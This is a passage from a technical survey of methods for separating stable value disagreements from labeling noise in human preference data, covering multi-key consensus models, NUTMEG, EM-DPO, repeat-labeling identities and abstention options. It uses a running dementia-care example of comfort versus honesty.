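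The ratio also fails when two camps oppose each other on every item. In the earlier example of seven annotators who favor comfort and three who favor honesty, the seven have a value of 0.9 and the three have −0.9. One pattern explains the whole table, so the ratio is very large, and only the minus signs show the split. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula for competence uses absolute values, so it would give all ten annotators the same score.

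### More than one answer key

Romney and colleagues did not intend their model for personal preferences. A later version, in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014), comes closer to what a developer needs. It lets each person follow one of several answer keys and measures competence against that key, so a consistent dissenter can count as competent.

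Under this model, the correlation between two people's answers is the product of each person's correlation with their own key and the correlation between the two keys. In the example with 40 disputed items, two members of the same camp have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Two keys that agree on 60% of items have a correlation of 0.2, so members of different camps have a correlation of 0.16. The number of large eigenvalues is a rough guide to the number of keys. Researchers fit the model with different numbers of keys and keep the smallest number that reproduces the observed eigenvalues.

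In a simulation with three cultures of 20 people each, 30 items were enough to assign all 60 people to the correct culture. Anders and colleagues report recovering cultures with as few as six members, but they warn that an extra culture may not show up in the eigenvalues if it is small or if its answer key closely resembles another. A principled minority may well be small and have a key close to the majority's, since people who refuse to deceive a patient can agree with everyone else about recipes and tax returns.

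The computer scientists Tian and Zhu developed a similar idea for online workers in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*. When a subjective task has several reasonable answers, workers may group around different answers, and Tian and Zhu call these groups schools of thought. Methods built for a single correct answer don't carry over easily to such tasks.

### NUTMEG: one true label per group

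Another approach is to give the model each annotator's group. In *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), each item has one true label for every group. On each item, an annotator either gives their own group's true label or "spams", meaning they label from personal habit without regard to the item. The model jointly estimates the groups' labels and each annotator's competence, which is their probability of not spamming. If three members of a group choose B and nobody else does, B is probably that group's label, but if only one member chooses B and the rest of the group choose A, the B is probably spam.

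Ivey and colleagues first simulated 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, who labeled 500 items with five labels per item. The two groups had opposite true labels on some items. NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model with only one true label per item. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's labels, although raising the spam rate from 0 to 25% lowered accuracy by about four points. The simulated annotators followed the model's assumptions exactly, which real people won't do.

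The number of labels needed depended heavily on the size of the minority. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of the items and annotators spammed 10% of the time. With a minority of 30%, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on that group's views, but a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15 labels per item. The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because copying the majority's true labels would score 80%.

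The main obstacle is that few minority annotators see each item. If a developer assigns five annotators at random, 59% of items get no label from a 10% minority, compared with 17% for a 30% minority. NUTMEG can fill in the missing labels using other items on which the remaining groups gave the same labels. If the minority usually agrees with the majority, this method will usually give the minority the majority's label, even on items where the minority would have disagreed. Recruiting enough annotators from each group works better than adding random ones, as Ivey and colleagues also conclude.

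They then tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping annotators by gender, age, race and education. They trained classifiers to predict the distribution of each group's labels. On politeness, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions than majority votes, MACE or the raw labels. On offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that these groups did not systematically disagree about offensiveness. For example, some people in any demographic group might object to an encouraging remark because it contains a swear word.

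Grouping annotators by demographics can hide disagreement in this way. If both women and men split 70/30 on the dementia item, NUTMEG will probably assign the comforting answer to both groups and treat the 30% in each as spam. People who regularly put honesty first will also get low competence scores, just as they would in a model with one truth for everyone. Ivey and colleagues note that demographics explain a substantial part of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Developers could group annotators by their past labels instead, but Ivey and colleagues did not test this.

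### Sorting annotators by their comparisons

In preference data, annotators often judge different prompts, so a developer may have few matches to count. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, get around this by training a separate chatbot for each annotator type and checking which one best predicts each person's choices. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, combines the EM algorithm with direct preference optimization:

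1. Choose a number of types, make one copy of the starting chatbot for each, and group the annotators roughly. Without some initial difference, the copies would all learn the same thing.
2. For each annotator and type, multiply the probabilities that the type's chatbot gives to all of that person's choices. Multiply the result by the type's share of the pool, then rescale so that each person's probabilities sum to 1.
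3. Update the shares, and retrain each chatbot on everyone's comparisons, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to that type.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose the honesty type makes up 30% of the pool. Its chatbot gives each honest choice a probability of 0.6, and the other type's chatbot gives it 0.4. After one honest choice, an annotator has a 39% chance of belonging to the honesty type. After ten honest choices and two comforting ones, the odds are (3/7) × 1.5⁸, or about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. The algorithm can combine these weak clues because each choice is linked to the annotator who made it.

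Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with 1,500 simulated annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each of whom answered 32 opinion questions. Compared with a single model, the best of the sorted models raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.0% for the British, who were the smallest group, and from 75.4% to 76.7% for the Pakistanis. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points for the Indonesians and 0.7 for the Mexicans. The separation between preferred and rejected answers improved for all four groups. But the simulation drew each answer from the annotator's national poll results, so annotators differed consistently only by nationality, and the study did not test whether the method can find a moral minority within a country.

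Multiplying across a person's comparisons requires at least two comparisons from that person. In another experiment, two of three simulated personalities had exactly opposite preferences, and accuracy for those two was 51.5% and 55.0%, hardly better than chance. When two opposite types are equally common, their combined answers to every comparison split 50/50, as they would if nobody had a preference. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can avoid this problem.

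With enough comparisons from one person, types are unnecessary. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, a varied enough set of comparisons determines the weights. This takes at least as many comparisons as there are features, and a realistic reward model has very many features. The proof also assumes that we know the probability of each choice, which we can't learn from a single click.

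EM-DPO also assumes a fixed number of distinct types, although preferences probably vary continuously, and its results depend on the starting groups. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) object that the method lacks guarantees and that identifying the types takes further assumptions.

### One chatbot for several types

Shirali and colleagues ask what a developer needs to know to train one chatbot for a mixed population. They take the average reward across types as the goal. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of a type's rewards, so the goal should not depend on that level. Raising one type's level doesn't change how answers rank by average reward, but it can change which type counts as worst off, and therefore which answer is best under a rule that protects the worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak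 conditions, only weighted averages rank answers independently of these levels. Equal weight per person is the natural choice among those averages.

Anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine which answer has the higher average reward. In the dementia item, A gets 70% of the votes. If all annotators have the same mild preference for A, its average reward is 0.85 higher than B's. But A would also get 70% of the votes if 80% of annotators chose it with probability 0.875, a reward gap of 1.95, and the other 20% almost never chose it, a gap of −10. The average gap would then be 0.8 × 1.95 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.44, which favors B.

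Like the Bradley-Terry model, this calculation treats the minority's consistency as strength of feeling, but someone might choose B every time without caring much about it. Shirali and colleagues accept that a reward function may not always exist, and that choosing an average is both a social and a technical question.

Standard training on anonymous data instead ranks answers by Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers an answer to a random alternative from the dataset. In one example, one type of annotator strongly favors long summaries, another strongly favors short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones win 50.3% of their comparisons against either, so direct preference optimization ranks them first. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Using rewards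 estimated from 1,519 survey questions, Shirali and colleagues found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking on 306 of them.

#### Two comparisons by the same person

Linking just two comparisons by each annotator allows a partial correction. Let σ be the Bradley-Terry curve that turns a reward gap into a choice probability, let ḡ be the average gap, and let V be the variance of the gap between people. Then

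vote share for A ≈ σ(ḡ) + ½ · σ″(ḡ) · V.

Standard training keeps only the first term, as if V were zero. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator in a broad class covering most practical methods can recover V from anonymous data. With linked pairs, they train a model to predict how often one person would choose A on both of two comparisons. They then give it the same comparison twice and subtract the square of the vote share from its prediction. For the dementia item, the difference is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0 if errors are independent and 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 if there is a stable bloc. Dividing this difference by σ′(ḡ)² gives V.

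The training pairs usually contain two different comparisons, so the model has to extrapolate to a person judging the same comparison twice. The formula is also approximate and gets less accurate when people's gaps differ widely, as they do in a pool with a firm minority. The formula still helped in a simulation with three types whose favorite answers lay at different points on a circle. Standard training favored the middle type's answer, while the corrected version favored the answers with the highest average reward.

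#### Labels from every type

With one label from each type on every comparison, a developer can train a chatbot directly toward the highest average reward, but only by using the comparisons on which all types agree. If g_u is type u's reward gap in favor of A, then

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(Σ g_u),

because the denominators of the Bradley-Terry formula cancel. The unanimous labels therefore look like the choices of a single annotator whose gap is the sum of everyone's gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average.

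Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a direct training loss can reliably find the best chatbot only if it discards every comparison with a dissenting label. This holds for losses that depend on the text only through the probabilities that the trained and starting chatbots give it.

The loss of data is worst on contested items. If two types choose A 95% of the time and two choose B 95% of the time, all four agree on only about one occasion in 220, and only when two of them go against their usual preference. The method's evidence about the disagreement has to come from these rare cases.

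In a test with three simulated types of annotator that preferred long, short or medium-length text, using only unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. For direct preference optimization, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers drew new labels for each comparison until all three types agreed, and these figures don't account for the discarded labels. For developers who know each annotator's type, they suggest a method that uses labels more efficiently: training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and relabeling the data with the averages. This method also uses the dissenting labels, but it requires training and storing several models.

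## Asking the same annotator again

Comparing an annotator's labels across items won't reveal a conviction that affects only one item. A developer can detect one by showing the annotator the same item twice. If the people who chose honesty on the dementia item mostly choose it again two weeks later, the 70/30 split comes largely from stable differences between people. If a mostly different 30% choose it the second time, the split comes mostly from individuals changing their answers between sessions.

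Score A as +1 and B as −1 again, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be one annotator's two answers. An annotator of type z has an average answer of m(z). Saravanan and colleagues assume that the two answers are independent once we know the type, so the product Y₁Y₂ averages m(z)² for that type. Over the whole pool,

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − E[Y₁]·E[Y₂] = E[m(z)²] − μ² = τ.

The covariance of a person's two answers is therefore the persistent disagreement, which anonymous labels leave open.

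It is often easier to work with rates of disagreement. The product of two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so its average is 1 − 2D, where D is how often they differ. For one annotator asked twice, 1 − 2D_same = μ² + τ. Two different annotators answer independently, so 1 − 2D_diff = μ². Subtracting one equation from the other gives

D_diff − D_same = τ/2.

On the dementia item, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. How much of that disagreement reflects values rather than labeling noise depends on how often the same annotator gives a different answer when asked again.

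| One annotator's two answers differ | τ | First-round B voters who choose B again |
|---|---|---|
| 42% of the time | 0 | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 0.44 | 67% |
| Never | 0.84 | 100% |

In the first row, annotators disagree with themselves as often as with each other, and those who chose B are no more likely than anyone else to choose it next time. In the last row, all the variance in the labels persists when the same annotators are asked again.

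Repeats don't show how many people lack a preference. For that, the form has to let them abstain.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

Few researchers in language processing check whether annotators give the same answer when asked again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers in the field and found 56 that report how often annotators agree with themselves. More than half of those concern machine translation, and 15 don't give enough detail to work out how long the researchers waited before asking again.

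Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test. They took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and paid online workers to label them twice, two weeks apart. Of the 30 workers who started, 16 finished both rounds.

| Task | Two annotators agree | One annotator agrees with their earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
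| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |

The identity also holds for averages over items. On offensiveness, annotators disagreed with each other on 31.7% of the items and with their own earlier labels on 25.6%. The gap of 6.1 points gives an average τ of about 0.12, and momentary variation could account for about four fifths of the disagreement between people. These figures are rough because there were only 16 annotators, but they give reason to doubt that disagreements about offensive language are mostly about values.

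The two middle tasks have three possible labels, so the gap no longer equals τ/2, but it still measures stable differences. The gap was widest, at 14 points, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which seems like a matter of logic. Labels were no more stable on social tasks than on linguistic ones, contrary to what Abercrombie and colleagues had expected.

They had also hoped to sort items by the two kinds of agreement. An item would be subjective if people disagreed with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they also disagreed with themselves. To test this, two researchers read the items and classed each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The classes did not predict the agreement rates (p = 0.26), but the two researchers hardly agreed with each other, so unreliable classes may partly explain the result.

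Answers to contested moral choices can be steadier. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies analyzed answers from 52 participants, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, and the researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their details to make the repeats harder to notice. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs with an obvious answer, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs.

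Choices between one controversial pair of patients split much like the dementia item. About 72% favored a patient who had waited seven years and would gain five years of life over one who had waited three years and would gain ten. (The patients also differed in weight, working hours and elderly dependents.) The average participant gave their usual answer 87.9% of the time. Someone who gives their usual answer with probability s will answer differently on two occasions with probability 2s(1 − s), which averages about 17% after allowing for the spread between participants. Two different people would disagree about 40% of the time, so τ is roughly 2 × (0.40 − 0.17), or a little under 0.5, and more than half of the variance in these choices was persistent.

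Slips explain little of the rest. After each choice, a window showed participants which patient they were about to save and let them change their answer, but they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste doesn't explain it either, since people took longer on all three controversial pairs when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). Answers also varied most when the person's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Both patterns suggest that people found these choices hard.

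In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' details as the sessions went on. They might have been tired, or worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even when collected over time, don't show why a person changed.

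There is less evidence for chatbot data because the widely used datasets rarely have one person rate the same output twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. They found two datasets that allow some comparison. In PRISM, the same annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart, out of 100, to 20% of pairs of nearly identical exchanges. In PluriHarms the figure was 36%, but some of the paired prompts differed in meaning. The researchers then examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange, and judged that 25 of them (57%) expressed no real preference. They had picked these cases for being inconsistent, so that percentage can't be generalized to all ratings.

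An annotator can be almost perfectly consistent when rules settle the answer. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents and made the same decision more than 99% of the time when a phrase recurred weeks or months later. The paper treats this as an upper bound because stock phrases are the easiest to label consistently. Interpretation is less stable, even for experts. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled what each segment does in the story. Months later, the reader divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The new labels followed much the same sequence of functions but started one step earlier or later, so unstable labels aren't necessarily random.

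### Recovering the usual answer

A developer who knows how often people waver can try to reconstruct how they would split if nobody did. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define an annotator's primary label as the one they would give most often if they judged an item attentively many times, with no memory of earlier answers. Let f be the probability that a label differs from the annotator's primary label. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is the primary label, so the rate of self-disagreement is

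r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

If a fraction v* of annotators have A as their primary label, the observed vote share is v = (1 − f)·v* + f·(1 − v*), and therefore

v* = (v − f) / (1 − 2f).

This is the same correction as in the anchor method, except that each annotator's own usual answer replaces the single true label. On the dementia item, self-disagreement of 42% gives f = 0.3 and v* = 1, which leaves no minority. Self-disagreement of 20% gives f = 0.11 and a split of 76 to 24. If annotators never contradict themselves, the split stays at 70 to 30.

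Few items have enough repeated labels for their own estimate of f, so Gordon and colleagues pooled items with similar vote shares. They used a version of the Jigsaw data with 1.8 million comments and about 100,000 repeated labels. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so f is about 0.18.

They then drew test labels from the estimated primary labels and scored classifiers against them using ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic example above a non-toxic one, with 0.5 for guessing. One toxicity model scored 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against primary labels. A hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer fell from 1 to 0.734. Most of the real model's shortfall therefore seems to come from people who consistently disagree with the majority, and a better model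 of the majority would not remove it. Against the raw labels, which still include the wavering, the hypothetical classifier scored 0.697, so removing the wavering recovered only a small part of the drop.

When a dataset had no repeats, Gordon and colleagues predicted each annotator's labels from those of annotators with similar records and treated the prediction errors as departures from the primary label. This is a risky substitute for asking again. On a dataset of adult web pages that did have repeats, this method estimated f at 23%, compared with 5% from the repeats. The method is also poor, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, at predicting someone whose stable opinions match no group, so it would count those opinions as noise.

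They checked the version with real repeats on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labeled the same comment at least three times, which is enough to roughly identify the primary label. The correction closed 27% of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy and the accuracy based on those primary labels, and 36% of the corresponding gap in ROC AUC.

One reason for caution is that the formula assumes everyone who judges an item wavers equally. Three hypothetical pools all give 70% for A, with self-disagreement of 20%:

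| Who wavers on the dementia item | Annotators whose usual answer is B | Annotators who would choose B three times running |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who usually choose A | 18% | 18.6% |
| Everyone equally | 24% | 17.0% |
| Only people who usually choose B | 45% | 13.3% |

In the last pool, nearly half the annotators favor honesty but choose the comforting answer a third of the time. The formula would give 24% for all three pools. The value of τ, 0.44, is correct for each pool, because the repeat identity holds even when some annotators waver more than others. A third answer from each annotator would begin to distinguish the pools.

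*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) relaxes the assumption differently, by fitting a separate noise rate for each annotator. It then uses the corrected labels to set a conservative bound on how well a classifier could do.

### No attitude, or a bad measurement?

Survey researchers have long argued over unstable answers. In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), Converse used a panel of American voters who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, answers four years apart correlated about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the four-year correlation should have been weaker. Converse proposed that some people held fixed opinions and the others, who had no attitude on the issue, answered as if at random. The question that best fit this explanation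 asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

The political scientist Christopher Achen disagreed in "Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response" (1975). He reanalyzed the same panel on the assumption that each answer combines a real attitude with measurement error. After he corrected for the error, the attitudes looked very stable. The errors were not much larger among voters with less education or less interest in politics, which suggests that they didn't come mainly from people without real opinions. Achen mainly blamed vague questions.

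Both men relied on having three waves. Suppose that answers in two waves correlate at 0.4. The question may measure attitudes perfectly while many people change their minds, or attitudes may be fixed while the question measures them badly. Let ρ be the reliability of the question, meaning the share of the variance in answers that comes from real attitudes, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the correlations between real attitudes in successive waves. If reliability is constant, errors are independent, and attitudes in the third wave depend on the first only through the second, then

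r₁₂ = ρ·s₁₂, r₂₃ = ρ·s₂₃ and r₁₃ = ρ·s₁₂·s₂₃,

so that ρ = r₁₂·r₂₃ / r₁₃. Unreliability weakens each observed correlation once, however long the interval, while real change accumulates.

| r₁₂ and r₂₃ | r₁₃ | Reliability ρ | Stability of attitudes between waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.40 |

The first row resembles the pattern that Converse noticed. Given the assumptions, it rules out gradual change but doesn't distinguish his explanation from Achen's. For example, two pools could each split evenly on a question. In a pool like Converse's, 20% always choose A, 20% always choose B and 60% toss a coin. In a pool like Achen's, half lean each way and everyone gives the answer they lean toward 82% of the time. In both pools, all the correlations and τ are 0.4, and 55% of people give the same answer three times. A fourth wave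 would separate the pools only slightly, with 47.5% of the first and 44.5% of the second giving the same answer four times.

A developer who agrees with Converse would discard the answers of people who have no attitude, while one who agrees with Achen would write a clearer question, or ask each person several times and average the results. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a later view, from Zaller's 1992 work, that people hold many considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. An annotator who thinks of the grandmother's distress one day and her right to the truth another has a reason for each answer, but no single fixed attitude for the question to measure.

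### When the second answer is not a fresh draw

The repeat identity holds only if the two answers are independent draws from an unchanged person. Memory is the most obvious way this assumption fails. Suppose everyone would choose A with probability 0.7 each time, so that τ is zero, but half the annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. Self-disagreement falls from 42% to 21%, so the developer calculates a τ of 0.42 and mistakes half of the variance for conviction.

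Waiting longer before asking again weakens memory but gives opinions time to change. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies that varied the interval, one from a week to a month and the other from a few minutes to a few days. In both, consistency fell as the interval grew. People may have forgotten their first answers or changed their minds, and a developer can't choose an interval that is certain to avoid both.

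A real change of mind instead lowers the estimate. If the pool consists of two firm camps, τ is 0.84. If five annotators in a hundred then switch camps in each direction for good reasons, self-disagreement is 10% and the estimate drops to 0.64, because the identity treats those ten changes as momentary variation. A question can be enough to change someone's mind. In interviews about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants revised their view of whether a patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

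Annotators can also change together. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) had two annotators score 250 texts a second time. Their first scores had barely correlated with each other, but their second scores correlated at 0.68, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. Random variation alone would not produce that result, so something must have changed for both of them, perhaps their understanding of the task. A developer can look for such a shift by checking whether annotators disagree with each other as much in the second round as in the first.

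#### Changing an answer on purpose

Some people vary their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected round. In the first part, the students got each question several times without warning, with other questions in between. In a later part, they got the same question three times in a row and knew in advance that they would.

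With the repeats spread out, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. With the repeats in a row, 71% still did, though they could hardly have forgotten their last answer or changed their tastes in between. In both parts, their answers varied almost only on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. At the end, 79% of those who reported varying their answers when the repeats were in a row said they had done it on purpose, typically to hedge. In the first part, 29% paid a small fee at least once to have a computer toss a coin to choose for them.

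Lotteries are very different from dementia care, but Agranov and Ortoleva also ran a short version about dividing money among participants, and 42% varied their answers there. Their later survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), reports a desire to randomize in several domains, including choices that affect other people. Researchers still dispute how much of the variation is deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that their test would not be decisive if tastes can fluctuate between consecutive questions. *Motivating Mixtures*, a newer experiment by Adeney, attributes most mixing to ordinary randomness in choice and only a small share to hedging or to an inability to rank the options.

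The identity can fail visibly when annotators deliberately vary their answers. Suppose 40% of annotators always choose the comforting answer, and the other 60% see merit in both and deliberately choose each once. A still gets 70% of the votes, but 60% of annotators contradict themselves, and the calculation gives τ = 2 × (0.42 − 0.60) = −0.36. A variance cannot be negative, so a clearly negative estimate shows that the answers are not independent draws. Annotators are more likely to alternate like this when they know that an item will return, which is a reason not to announce the repeats.

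If the annotators hedge without noticing the repeats, the estimate may be accurate but still misleading. Their τ will be low, so a developer following the rule Saravanan and colleagues propose would denoise the labels. But an annotator who picks honesty on some days and comfort on others may think a chatbot should do the same, or should offer the granddaughter both options.

### Mistakes that last

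A high τ has the opposite problem, because a stable error counts as persistent disagreement. If we asked the 100 annotators whose reasons we knew about the dementia item again a month later, the four who had meant to press A would press it, and the five who had answered in anger would have calmed down. If nine others slipped or lost their temper in their place, the vote would still be 70/30, and 18% of the annotators would have changed their answer. The identity then gives τ = 2 × (0.42 − 0.18) = 0.48.

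Of the 21 people who chose B both times, 15 think it wrong to deceive the grandmother and six still believe that she will remember the news. Asking again removed from the minority those who had chosen B by mistake or in anger, but not those who hold the false belief. To separate the six from the 15, the developer would have to explain what the illness does to memory before asking again, or ask all 21 why they chose B.

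## Offering more than two answers

An annotator with no preference may pick A one week and B the next, and so may one with a weak preference. Letting them abstain can help distinguish the two, which asking them the same question again won't do.

Suppose we add a third option, "no preference", to the form for the dementia item. Without that option, each of the three pools below would split 70/30.

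| Pool | A | B | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| A fifth have none | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Most have none | 40% | 0% | 60% |

With the third option, the minority in the last pool disappears, because nobody in that pool prefers B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the new form identifies both α, the share of annotators who abstain because they have no preference, and μ, the overall lean, which is the share for A minus the share for B. In every row, μ is 0.4.

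In these pools, people without a preference are assumed to split evenly when they have to choose. If they don't, the average forced label is μ + cα, where c runs from −1 (they all choose B) to 1 (they all choose A). In the earlier example, 60% had no preference and chose A because it came first. There μ was −0.2 and c was 1, so the average was 0.4 and A seemed to be ahead. A developer who doesn't know c can't even tell from forced choices which answer people prefer. The developer could find c by giving a random half of the annotators the forced form and the rest the abstention form, provided that people abstain on the second form exactly when they would guess on the first.

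### What abstention leaves open

An abstention option doesn't show whether the people who choose an answer would choose it again. The table compares three pools that split evenly under a forced choice.

| Pool | With an abstention option | One person's two forced choices match |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans toward A on some days and B on others | 50% A, 50% B | Half the time |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% A, 50% B | Always |
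| Nobody has a preference | Everyone abstains | Half the time |

A developer needs both abstention and repeats to recognize all three pools, because abstention separates only the third from the other two, and repeats separate only the second.

The same gap remains in less extreme pools. If 60% of a pool choose A, 20% choose B and 20% abstain, the earlier limit on τ, the persistent disagreement, allows any value from 0 to 0.64. If repeats of the dementia item give a τ of 0.44, α can still be anything from 0 to 0.40. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule based on repeats found the items with lasting divisions but confused wavering with a lack of preference. A rule based on abstentions found the items where people lacked a preference but confused wavering with lasting division. Only a rule that used both repeats and abstentions chose the right action reliably for every kind of item.

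### Four meanings of "neither"

Annotators may abstain on the dementia item for different reasons. One thinks the two answers are equally good, which is a tie. Another refuses to choose because she thinks a chatbot shouldn't advise families on this. A third is undecided and would settle on an answer with more time. A fourth finds the answers incomparable because comfort and honesty both matter to him and he sees no way to weigh one against the other. If the answers are tied, a developer can use either one, but indecision is a reason to give people more time or information, and incomparability may be a reason for the chatbot to present both options.

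A single "neither" button records only the combined total of ties and incomparability. If 20% press it, they could all be reporting ties, all incomparability, or any mixture. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for the two identify the share of each, though τ remains unknown. Refusals and indecision can be counted the same way if they have their own buttons.

Separate buttons help only if annotators can identify their own state of mind, and few people use the word "incomparable". A follow-up comparison can help tell these states apart. Philosophers use a small-improvement test, in which making one of two tied options slightly better should break the tie. A developer could fix a clumsy sentence in answer A and ask again. Someone who had judged the answers equal should now prefer A, while someone who finds them incomparable will probably still abstain. Someone who refuses on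 principle will also abstain on other dementia prompts, even when one answer is plainly better.

Training methods that accept abstentions may treat them all as ties. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extend the Bradley-Terry model with a threshold θ that the advantage of one answer must exceed:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) − θ))).

The formula for B is the same with the rewards swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With their setting of θ = 0.5, two equally good answers tie 24% of the time, and two answers whose rewards differ by 3 tie 5% of the time. An abstention therefore always suggests that the rewards are close, which is the wrong inference about someone who refuses to choose. Guo and colleagues report that their method models preferences more accurately than direct preference optimization. But their ties were pairs of answers that GPT-4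 had given the same quality score, so the experiments provide no evidence about why people abstain.

### Abstaining for other reasons

Some annotators abstain to save effort. If every item pays the same and abstaining lets workers skip a long prompt, people who do have a view will abstain on difficult items. Suppose a pool would have split 70/30 between A and B, but 30% of each side abstain for this reason. The developer sees 49% for A, 21% for B and 30% abstaining, and wrongly concludes that 30% have no preference. A short compulsory question after each abstention would remove most of the effort saved. Mixing in comparisons between a sensible answer and gibberish would also expose workers who abstain even when the choice is obvious.

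People also differ in how readily they abstain. The model by Guo and colleagues gives everyone the same threshold, but a person who answers only when certain will abstain more than one who answers on a hunch. Such differences can shrink a minority's share of the answers. Suppose 70 annotators lean toward A and abstain 10% of the time, while 30 lean toward B and abstain half the time because they know their view is unpopular. On average, 63 choose A, 15 choose B and 22 abstain. B then receives 19% of the choices, although 30% of the annotators lean toward it.

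Giving the abstention form to the same people twice can reveal this. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated abstentions identify how much people vary in their readiness to abstain and how that readiness relates to their preferences. In the example, 54% of the people who abstain the first time but choose the second time pick B. A developer would learn that abstainers lean toward B, but not whether they hesitate because their views are weak or because they set a higher bar for expressing them.

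### Choosing the best of three

A form can also offer a third answer instead of an abstention button. Everyone still has to choose, but Chidambaram and colleagues show that a single choice among three answers can reveal differences between people that a single choice between two cannot.

In this model, an annotator's reward is again a weighted sum of known features, with weights β that differ from person to person. The probability of picking an answer is exp(its reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all the answers offered. Economists call this logit choice, and with two answers it is the Bradley-Terry model. The aim is to learn how β is distributed across the population.

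One comparison per person is not enough to tell value disagreement from labeling noise. Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has the opposite weights, −β. If the first half picks A from some pair with probability q, the second half picks it with probability 1 − q, so the average is 1/2 on every pair. The average is also 1/2 on every pair if everyone's weights are zero, meaning that nobody has any preference. Even with infinitely many annotators, one comparison from each would not be enough to tell the two populations apart.

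We now give the dementia item a third answer, which suggests changing the subject without mentioning the husband. We score the answers −1, 0 and 1 for honesty and assume that honesty is the only feature that matters.

| Answer | Weight of 2 on honesty | Weight of −2 | Half the population each | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is out for now | 2% | 87% | 44% | 33% |
| Change the subject | 12% | 12% | 12% | 33% |
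| He has died | 87% | 2% | 44% | 33% |

The middle answer is rarely anyone's favorite when the population consists of two opposed camps, so its low share gives them away.

A short calculation shows why the third answer helps. Let one answer have a small amount of honesty x and let the others have none. The share of people who choose it is approximately

1/2 + (1/4)·E[β]·x with two answers, and

1/3 + (2/9)·E[β]·x + (1/27)·E[β²]·x² with three.

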